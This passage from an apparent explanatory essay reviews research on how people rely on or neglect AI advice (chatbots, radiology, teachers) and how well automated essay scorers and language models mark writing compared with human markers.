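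The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to accept a wrong answer. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. A countdown did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists either. A correct chatbot could more than make up for the lack of time. Under the time limit, participants who used it at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct, much better than people with no time limit did without it. When it was wrong, they got only 12.1% right.

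In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had become more selective about when to follow it.

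Participants who received money and feedback were more accurate than the control group, both with a faulty chatbot (45.5% versus 30.7%) and on the question without a chatbot (64.2% versus 42.4%). But the faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the control group. Money and feedback improved their reasoning overall but did not protect them from the chatbot's wrong answers. Because they received both together, the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

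Some people deferred much more readily than others. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the pooled data, people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to overrule the chatbot and get the question right.

### The break-even point

How often would the chatbot have to be right for access to it to help? If it is right with probability p, the average accuracy of the people in Study 1 would be:

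0.710p + 0.315(1 − p)

This exceeds their unaided accuracy of 0.458 once p passes about 0.36. These people would have been better off with a chatbot that was wrong on six questions in ten than with none, because they often got the questions wrong by themselves and often ignored it. In general, the break-even point is (H − W) / (R − W), where H is accuracy without the machine, R is accuracy when the machine is right and W is accuracy when it is wrong. The same calculation for Study 3 gives a different answer for people with a reason to be careful:

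| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The figures for Study 3 are rougher because each participant answered only one question on their own. But the pattern makes sense, since people who are good at a task have more to lose from bad advice and so need a better adviser.

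If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the formula gives an average accuracy of about 67% for people using it, which is 21 points better than people did alone but 23 points worse than the chatbot. Out of 100 questions, they would correctly answer about 64 of the 90 that the chatbot gets right and about three of the ten that it gets wrong. Working alone, they would have got four or five of those ten. So they would lose one or two correct answers because of bad advice, far fewer than the 26 they would miss by not using good advice.

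Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Nave's view that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". At 90% reliability, the chatbot would still harm these people when it was wrong, but they would lose more by not using its help when it was right.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way however reliable the chatbot was, but they probably would not. As it improved, they would likely consult it more often and check it less. If they came to accept everything from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would repeat all its mistakes and their over-reliance rate would be as high as possible, but their overall accuracy would rise from 67% to 90%. If the chatbot made frequent errors, people might stop consulting it, which would limit both the harm and the help.

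Whether people notice a machine's error also depends on the kind of error. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting. Another system's mistakes might be strange enough for anyone to notice, or too subtle for most people to catch.

### When people trust machines too little

Psychologists were studying people's reluctance to use superior formulas long before chatbots existed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people so often choose human forecasters over more accurate algorithms. They cite an analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

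In the first of their five experiments, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. One group first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each forecast that came close enough.

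People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had just watched it do better than they did. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own forecasts was not the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route, but will usually excuse the same mistake in themselves.

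Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency in people who had not seen the machine fail. They gave everyone identical advice and changed only its stated source, which the experiments with pilots and pathologists did not do. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the true figure. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Similar differences appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. Researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer the human advice.

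Even moving 45% of the way towards the advice was probably too little. Moving about halfway is sensible when the advice comes from one other person, and this advice was better because it averaged 415 earlier guesses. The algorithm label therefore made people rely on the advice more, but not too much.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The aversion came from watching the model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had experience of forecasting. National security professionals relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

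The motivated participants in Shaw and Nave's third study followed more of the chatbot's right answers even though feedback showed them that it made mistakes. The type of task may explain this. A person can check the answer to a puzzle, and so can reject a bad one without giving up on the chatbot. Nobody can check a forecast of a stranger's career in that way, so someone who has lost confidence in the model can only trust it less in general.

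### Professionals who underweight the machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Most of the conditions they looked for have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists performed better when they were shown the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, but not when they were shown the AI's predictions.

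Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by about 18%. This helped when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before seeing it)

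The odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and their logarithm is used because it lets independent pieces of evidence be added together. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight but gave their own opinion nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

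Their other mistake was double counting. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray will often base their estimates on the same features, but the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI then puts it at 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But the AI's estimate is probably based on the same shadow and is lower than hers, so she should probably lower her own.

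Underweighting the AI could not by itself have made the radiologists' decisions worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting can move them in the wrong direction. Professionals can therefore rely on a machine too little on average and still be misled by it in particular cases, so this result is consistent with the clinical experiments in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy.

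Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists keep making these mistakes. In the best arrangement, the AI decides some cases alone, radiologists decide most of the others without seeing its prediction, and they see the prediction in only a few cases. The AI dates from 2019 and reads only the image, so the best division may differ for a newer system.

Family doctors in Denmark were also wary of AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 of them written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a diagnostic result randomly presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test of the same accuracy. The doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it. They may have trusted the AI too little or the dipstick too much. Doctors who did use the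 AI double counted overlapping evidence, as the radiologists had, which led to more antibiotic prescribing.

### Do people and machines do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

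The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using an AI that was 73% accurate at two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

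In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A person who ends up less accurate than the AI must have rejected its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. The hotel result is therefore mainly a case of under-reliance, though participants presumably also accepted some of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This would explain why people gained from the AI's help with birds but wasted some of it on hotel reviews.

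Other researchers have since questioned how general the loss is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and found tentative evidence that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone in the few experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out.

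For generative AI, the best summary is an update of the earlier analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, who had AI agents find the papers and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier figure, −0.23, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors they missed. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this compares different studies and may reflect other differences among them.

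### What changes as machines improve

A person who reviews a machine's answers improves the result only by correcting more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose that the machine is right with probability p, and that the reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Review then helps if:

c(1 − p) > sp

In Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, their review would have improved the results only if the chatbot was right less than about 73% of the time. In Study 3, which added money and feedback, the limit was about 84%. If a machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes must change fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers to wrong ones to improve the results. A reviewer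 whose skill stays the same can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse as the machine gets better.

This is a strong argument for deferring to accurate machines, but p has to be the machine's accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the over-reliance test used 122 questions that had gone to people because the model had low confidence in its answers. The model was right on only 46 of them. A reviewer who deferred on those questions because of the model's overall record would usually have been wrong.

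Average accuracy also weights all errors equally. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues typically made decisions as if missing a condition were about twice as bad as a false alarm. A machine that makes fewer mistakes in total could still do more harm if more of them are missed diagnoses.

It also matters who the errors affect. If Anna's software gets five essays in 100 wrong, the errors might be spread randomly among her students, or they might fall mostly on students with an unusual style, who would then lose marks in every exam. In both cases, the software's average accuracy is the same and Anna does not bear the consequences of its mistakes.

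Errors do more damage when many reviewers share them. If three teachers each make the right pass-or-fail decision on 80% of essays, and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, because the other two will usually outvote a teacher who makes a mistake. If all three instead always follow the same software, which is right 85% of the time, each teacher becomes more accurate, but the panel's accuracy falls to 85% because they all make the same mistakes.

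This may also be why people and AI do well together in some studies and disappoint in others. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. The people and the AI systems made different errors, which cancelled out. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis before giving an opinion may repeat its error instead of cancelling it.

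All these calculations are based on a known p, and they leave out any effect on the reviewer's own ability over the years. Laboratory researchers know how often the machine is right because they set the rate themselves, but a school has to estimate it by comparing the software's scores with marks from teachers who have not seen those scores. If its teachers get used to marking with the score on the screen, the school will have fewer independent marks to compare. Even if the software's scores closely match those of good markers, both may be rewarding the wrong things.

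## What an automated essay score measures

In the invented case, Anna's software gave 14 out of 20 to an essay that answers the wrong question. A program can make this mistake and still agree closely with human markers on thousands of other essays, because it may give similar marks for different reasons. We therefore need to know not only whether its scores are consistent but also how valid they are, meaning how well they measure what people take them to measure.

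### Scoring by counting

Page's Project Essay Grade set the pattern that most essay scorers followed until language models arrived. Developers take a few hundred essays that people have marked, and a computer measures whatever it can about each one, such as its average word length. Page called these measurements "proxes" because they approximate the intrinsic qualities, or "trins", that a reader cares about. Average word length, for example, might stand in for good diction.

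A regression then works out how much weight each measurement should get:

predicted mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the measurements for one essay and the b's are the weights. The computer chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human marks. It can then mark a new essay by measuring it, multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding up the results. The weights reflect that long words went with high marks in the human-marked essays, whatever the reason.

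The Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used its own scorer, e-rater, since 1999. An early version, described in *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique* (1998), ran a separate regression for each essay question to pick out the most predictive features. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett criticised this general approach because no worked-out theory linked the features to good writing, and because the weights were optimal only for predicting the scores of a particular group of readers.

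*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a simpler version that uses the same ten features for every question. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure how rare and how long the words are. Two compare the essay's words with those in essays on the same question that human markers had placed at each score level. The last two concern structure. "Organisation" measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion, and "development" is the average length of these parts.

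E-rater converts each of its ten features to a number of standard deviations above or below the average, takes a weighted average of them, and rescales the result so that its scores have the same average and spread as a human marker's. Organisation and development generally get the most weight. The two features that depend on the question together get an average of only 15% of the weight.

This makes Anna's 14 easy to understand. Suppose an essay on the wrong question is one standard deviation above average on the eight general features and two standard deviations below average on the two that depend on the question. Its weighted average is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−2) = 0.55, still well above the middle. ETS also ran separate checks that flagged anomalous essays and withheld their scores, so e-rater might have caught this one, but a reader could not have detected the problem from the score alone.

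Length is a harder problem. Attali and Burstein tried to keep their features independent of it, but an essay scores higher on organisation if it has more of the expected parts, and higher on development if those parts are longer. They also note that a program that only counted words would agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid", they write.

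### Scoring with a language model

A language model can mark an essay without any fitted weights. The user gives it an instruction, a scale, the essay and usually a rubric (a description of what each mark requires). The model produces a mark as it produces any other text, by calculating the probability of each possible continuation and choosing one. Nobody selects the features that influence the mark, and they are hard to list afterwards.

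The instruction given to a model can be very short. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tried two versions. One told the model it was an expert grader and gave it only the scale and the names of any separate traits to be marked. The other included the full rubric. They set the models to always choose the most probable output, so that the same essay would get the same mark.

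Unlike a regression, a language model can also produce written reasons for a score. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' feedback generally contained more praise and less criticism when they gave a higher mark. The comments were consistent with the marks, but both could still be wrong.

Another method compares essays instead of marking them. In *Can you find the AI howler?*, No More Marking, a British assessment provider, explains that it now shows a language model two scripts and asks which is better. It combines thousands of these judgements into a measurement scale. Teachers have used the same technique, called comparative judgement, for nearly a decade.

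### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of essays that two markers give the same mark. Adjacent agreement also counts essays on which their marks differ by one point. The 1998 e-rater paper used adjacent agreement, which was also the standard for agreement between human markers.

On a short scale, adjacent agreement is very easy to achieve. Suppose a human marker gives 30 essays a 1, 40 essays a 2 and 30 essays a 3, and a machine gives all 100 essays a 2. Their adjacent agreement is 100%, even though the machine has not distinguished between the essays. Their exact agreement is 40%.

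Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the human gave mark i and the machine gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if each marker gave out the same marks but assigned them to essays at random. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared difference between the two marks, so a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

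In the example, the machine is one mark out on 60 essays, so the top of the fraction is 60. Its marks are all 2s, so shuffling them among the essays would change nothing, and the bottom is also 60. Kappa is 1 − 60/60, or zero.

Kappa tends to rise when the scale has more points and fall when the essays are all of similar quality, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. It also doesn't distinguish a marker who puts the essays in the right order but is too harsh from one who gives the right number of each mark to the wrong essays. For this reason, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and rank order separately when they tested language models on marking physics exam questions, essays and scientific plots. They found that the quality of the marking depended sharply on the type of task.

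### From agreement to judgement

People who think that a program judges writing as well as humans do usually base this on agreement. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The program's marks agree with human marks as closely as human markers agree with each other.
2. Both levels of agreement come from a fair comparison, on the kind of writing that the program will have to mark.
3. The human marks are a good measure of the quality of the writing.
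4. The program would still agree with good human markers on unusual essays, and on essays by students who know how it works.

The word-counting program shows why agreement alone is not enough. If better writers usually write more, the program might agree with excellent human markers in a fair comparison. But it would stop agreeing with them once students learned that padding their essays raised their marks.

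Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the program's marks are as good as a person's. Someone who thinks a marker has to understand an essay to judge it could accept this and still deny that the program judges anything.

### Was the 2012 comparison fair?

The best-known evidence for equal agreement comes from a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine companies' scoring programs with human readers on eight sets of student writing from six states. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones, and Shermis's university announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release.

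Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, disputed this the following year. In his critique, reprinted as *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), he points out that four of the eight sets did not test writing ability. One asked students to use a passage they had read to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable answers. Perelman thought a simple program could score these responses well by counting key phrases. In five of the sets the average response was under 175 words long, and the organisers had removed the paragraph breaks from all of them.

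Shermis and Hamner also compared the human readers with each other, but compared the programs with an official mark derived from the readers' marks. In four sets, the official mark was the higher of the two readers' marks. Suppose an essay is worth 3.4. The two readers might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and in three of these four cases the official mark is 4. A program tuned to official marks can learn to round up, but rounding up would not help a reader working alone to match the other reader.

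Only one set of essays allowed a direct comparison. Its official mark was the first reader's, so the second reader and the programs could be measured against the same mark. For ideas, organisation and style, the second reader's agreement with that mark had a kappa of 0.80, and the nine programs' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.74.

However, correcting the comparison does not always show that human readers agree with each other better than programs agree with them. In the first set, the official mark was normally the sum of the two readers' marks. A sum is easier to predict than a single reader's mark, because the readers' random errors partly cancel out. If a program has a correlation of r with each reader, and the readers have a correlation of ρ with each other, its correlation with their sum is 2r / √(2 + 2ρ), assuming that the readers' marks are equally spread out. The median program's correlation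 with the sum was 0.80 and ρ was 0.73, which makes r about 0.74. So the typical program agreed with each reader about as well as the readers agreed with each other. The seventh set also combined the two readers' marks, and the same calculation gives an r of 0.72, equal to ρ.

Perelman's comparisons are not always fair to the programs either. He notes that the readers of the first set agreed exactly on 64% of essays, while the median program matched the official mark on 44%. But exact agreement was easier for the readers, who chose from six marks, than for the programs, which had to match an official mark that could be anything from 2 to 12.

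The 2012 results therefore show only that the typical program matched a single trained reader on some sets of school writing and fell short on others. Any finer ranking is doubtful, because Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance. According to Perelman, Shermis later told the press that the major vendors had made leaving out such tests a condition of taking part.

### What the human marks are worth

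Performing as well as human markers is impressive only if the markers are good. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), an overview published by ETS, lists common faults in human marking. Some markers are consistently harsh or lenient, and some avoid the ends of the scale. They may also let one feature of an essay influence their judgement of the rest, mark an essay differently because of the one before it, or change their standards over time.

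Large testing programmes deal with these faults by training markers to apply a rubric, certifying them, monitoring their work, and retraining those who stray. The programmes also need markers to work fast. In 2012, people taking the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study, wrote over 1.3 million essays.

These conditions favour qualities that trained strangers can recognise quickly and agree on. Two markers will readily agree that an essay has a clear introduction and few spelling mistakes, but they are less likely to agree about a strange, possibly brilliant argument. A marker who often rewards such arguments may look unreliable to a supervisor. A program that reproduces these marks reproduces one hurried way of reading, which may leave out much of what a teacher like Anna looks for. Zhang adds that little published research examines how trained markers reach their decisions,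 so it is hard to say what a program fitted to their marks imitates.

The marks can also be unfair. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, cites research in which a typical marker undervalued essays containing non-standard English, even when the answers were otherwise equivalent. A program fitted to such marks will tend to reproduce their bias, but its developers may be able to identify the features responsible and adjust for them, which is harder to do with a human marker.

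Developers can also depart from human marks deliberately. Attali and Burstein let experts set the weights in e-rater by judgement, and found that a single fixed set of weights agreed with human markers about as well as weights fitted to each group of essays. A school that thought markers cared too much about length could, in principle, give length-related features less weight. But it could no longer cite high agreement with those markers as evidence that the new scores were better, and would have to justify its own idea of good writing instead.

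### Writing to fool the machine

Anyone who can produce the proxies without the quality can fool a program that relies on them. ETS tested this in a 2001 study by Powers and colleagues. According to an annotated bibliography from NCTE, an American association of English teachers, the researchers recruited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to try to trick e-rater. One entry repeated several paragraphs 37 times. Zhang reports that e-rater gave it the highest possible score and human markers gave it the lowest.

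ETS fixed this fault, but others remained. In 2014 Perelman and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. Commercial scorers, including e-rater, gave its essays high marks. In response, ETS researchers built a detector so that e-rater can flag BABEL essays.

The detector is a reasonable answer to a narrow problem, because no student can run BABEL in an exam hall and a scoring program only has to handle the essays people submit. But the detector recognises only one generator's output, and it leaves the scoring method unchanged. Zhang had a more realistic worry, that students might raise their scores by using sophisticated words and writing out long memorised passages. The sentences in these essays would make sense individually, so a gibberish detector would probably miss the essays. Zhang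 also concedes that some of these tricks work on human markers.

Language models may be harder to fool in these ways, because they respond to much more of what an essay says. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reviews No More Marking's first year with AI judges. In it, Daisy Christodoulou describes trying to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the judges and finding none that would work. This is encouraging, but it is one person's judgement of her own company's product, and the company had not yet carried out the systematic attacks it was planning. Students also need time to discover what a new marker rewards.

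### How well language models mark now

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, even for the same family of models. Kucia and colleagues tested five models on almost 40,000 essays from three public datasets, without training them on human marks. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a kappa of 0.60 on overall marks for essays by American school students. It did worse when marking traits such as grammar and organisation separately, with kappas of 0.41 and 0.32 on two sets of essays by learners of English. The models often marked grammar and similar points of correctness more harshly than people did.

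Mathew and colleagues found much weaker agreement. On two sets of essays from the 2012 competition, none of their six models had a kappa above 0.30 with the human markers, who had a kappa of 0.72 with each other. But some of the models were better at ranking the essays than at matching the markers' scores. On one of the sets, Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.57 with one of the human markers. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where on the scale to place the essays. The different prompts and essays probably explain some of the gap between the two studies, so it makes little sense to treat a model's kappa as a fixed property.

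Language models have a common fault of bunching their marks in the middle. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT give 50 first-year bioscience essays marks out of 100 on seven criteria. The average overall mark ranged from 3.6 below the human average to 7.3 above it, depending on the version and how the researchers set up the chat. The differences were much larger for individual essays, whose overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. For organisation, the gap reached 40 marks.

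The models also tended to give weak essays higher marks than a person would, and strong essays lower ones. The researchers estimated that an essay a person marked at 50 would get about 66 from the models, and one a person marked at 80 would get about 67, although a person would see the first as weak and the second as outstanding. Showing the models human marks, with or without feedback, did not reliably solve the problem.

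Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. Only one person marked each essay, and an essay that got an 80 was probably marked somewhat generously, so another person would on average give it less. But a second person's marks would normally be about as spread out as the first's. The models' marks were less spread out than the human marks in every condition, so the luck of getting a generous or harsh marker is not the whole explanation.

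The largest test of recent models on university essays shows the same fault. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports on a Cambridge-led project that gave 761 psychology essays from three British universities to three leading models and combined their marks. The results differed greatly between universities:

| University | Same degree class as human marker | Average gap (marks out of 100) | Kappa | Rank correlation |
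|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The Cambridge kappa is close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers, but the other two are lower. The individual models scored between 0.47 and 0.82 on a measure of spread where 1 means as spread out as the human marks. A university could stretch the marks out, as ETS does with e-rater's, but that would not fix the order of the essays, and the rank correlations show that the models often ranked them differently from the human markers.

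According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the models did best on the Cambridge essays because their grades had the narrowest range. A narrow range makes it easier to predict the right degree class, but it usually lowers kappa and rank correlation. The Cambridge essays had the highest of both, so something else must have helped. Part of the reason may be that the Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exams, while the Manchester ones were all coursework.

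The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary or more complex sentences. These effects were small, but the human marks had almost no relationship with the same features. This seems to contradict Mathew and colleagues, whose models were too generous to short essays. The difference may come from the human marks. People usually give longer essays much higher marks in school tests, perhaps because weaker writers run out of things to say, but not at university, where most students can fill the required length. A model that gave length the same moderate weight in both settings would give it too little weight in school tests and too much at university.

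Using several models gives limited protection against faults they share. OpRaise's three models agreed with each other more closely than with the human markers, with kappas above 0.74 for every pair of models. All three models' marks were bunched, so averaging them did not remove the bunching.

Comparative judgement gives more favourable results. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that their AI judges agree with human judges 82–83% of the time about which of two pieces of children's writing is better, while two human judges agree about 85% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the AI judges achieve about 65% of the possible improvement on chance, and the humans 70%. The method may help because a judge who must choose between two essays cannot call them both average. But agreement is easy when one essay is much better than the other, so the results depend on which pairs the judges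 saw. The figures also come from a company that sells the service, and Christodoulou and Wheadon do not name the model it uses.

Most of these studies used models that were already behind the best available when the results came out, and developers have since released stronger ones:

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Kucia and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
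| Mathew and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout |
| Kay and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 |
| OpRaise | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash |

The low kappas from Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 are therefore little evidence of how well the models a school could use today would mark. But a more capable model is not always a better marker. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next, and in tests by Kucia and colleagues, scores from the 405B version of Llama 3.1 agreed less with people's scores than those from the much smaller 70B version did. A model may be better at analysing writing than its predecessor and still be more or less generous than a particular exam board.

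### The case for machine marks

The strongest argument for machine marking is that human marking is not very reliable. The human judges in Page's study agreed only moderately with each other, and a student who gets a harsh marker may never find out. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements between human and AI judges after every assessment. She says most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting, which would mean that some of the machine's apparent errors are human ones.

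Machines are also far more consistent than Anna, who gave the same essay different marks a week apart. OpRaise had its three models mark 100 essays again over five days. Gemini gave the identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%. But a program can easily repeat its marks while measuring the wrong thing, and the word counter would repeat its marks 100% of the time.

In a more demanding test, Attali and Burstein took almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays on different questions, and checked whether those who did well on one also did well on the other. The correlation between the two scores was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human markers, so the program was about as consistent as two people combined. This shows that e-rater was measuring something stable about the students rather than accidents of a single essay. It doesn't prove that the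 scores are valid, because some students habitually write more than others, and a program that only counted words would pick that up too.

Besides saving money, fast scoring gives students feedback while they can still improve a draft. A teacher with a hundred essays may take weeks to return them, while a program can respond in seconds. A mark that is five points out does little harm on a draft, but in a final exam it could change a student's degree. Zhang made a similar distinction in 2013, accepting e-rater as the only marker for practice tests but not for high-stakes decisions.

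A consistent marker's errors are also easier to correct. If a program is always half a mark too harsh, a school can find this out by comparing its scores with careful human marks on a sample of essays, and then add half a mark to every score. Kucia and colleagues calculated that very few essays were often enough to reveal the bias in scores for grammar and other points of correctness, but that many more were typically needed for content and organisation.

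## How teachers respond to a machine's mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether a mark carries more weight because a computer gave it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece the same mark on the same work and varied only who was said to have given it. They describe the study as the first experiment on whether teachers can spot and correct wrong marks from an AI.

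### One wrong mark, two labels

In an online survey, each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI grading system. The researchers had actually chosen the mark themselves, and it was always wrong by three points.

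A list beside the work stated whether each of the five parts of the student's answer was correct. Four parts were correct in the harsh case, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient case, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the machine's 5 would be three points away in either case, while one who followed the list would be zero points away.

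| Case | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague's 5 | Average distance, AI's 5 | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

In the harsh case, teachers ended up an average of 0.200 further from the fair mark when they thought the 5 came from an AI, which is 14% of 1.384. Goulas and colleagues report 22% because they divide the adjusted difference, 0.300, by the same number. They adjust for factors including each teacher's county, subject, age, education and usual leniency. The labels were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar anyway, and the gap between 14% and 22% reflects small accidental differences between them. Either figure is defensible, and the confidence interval includes both.

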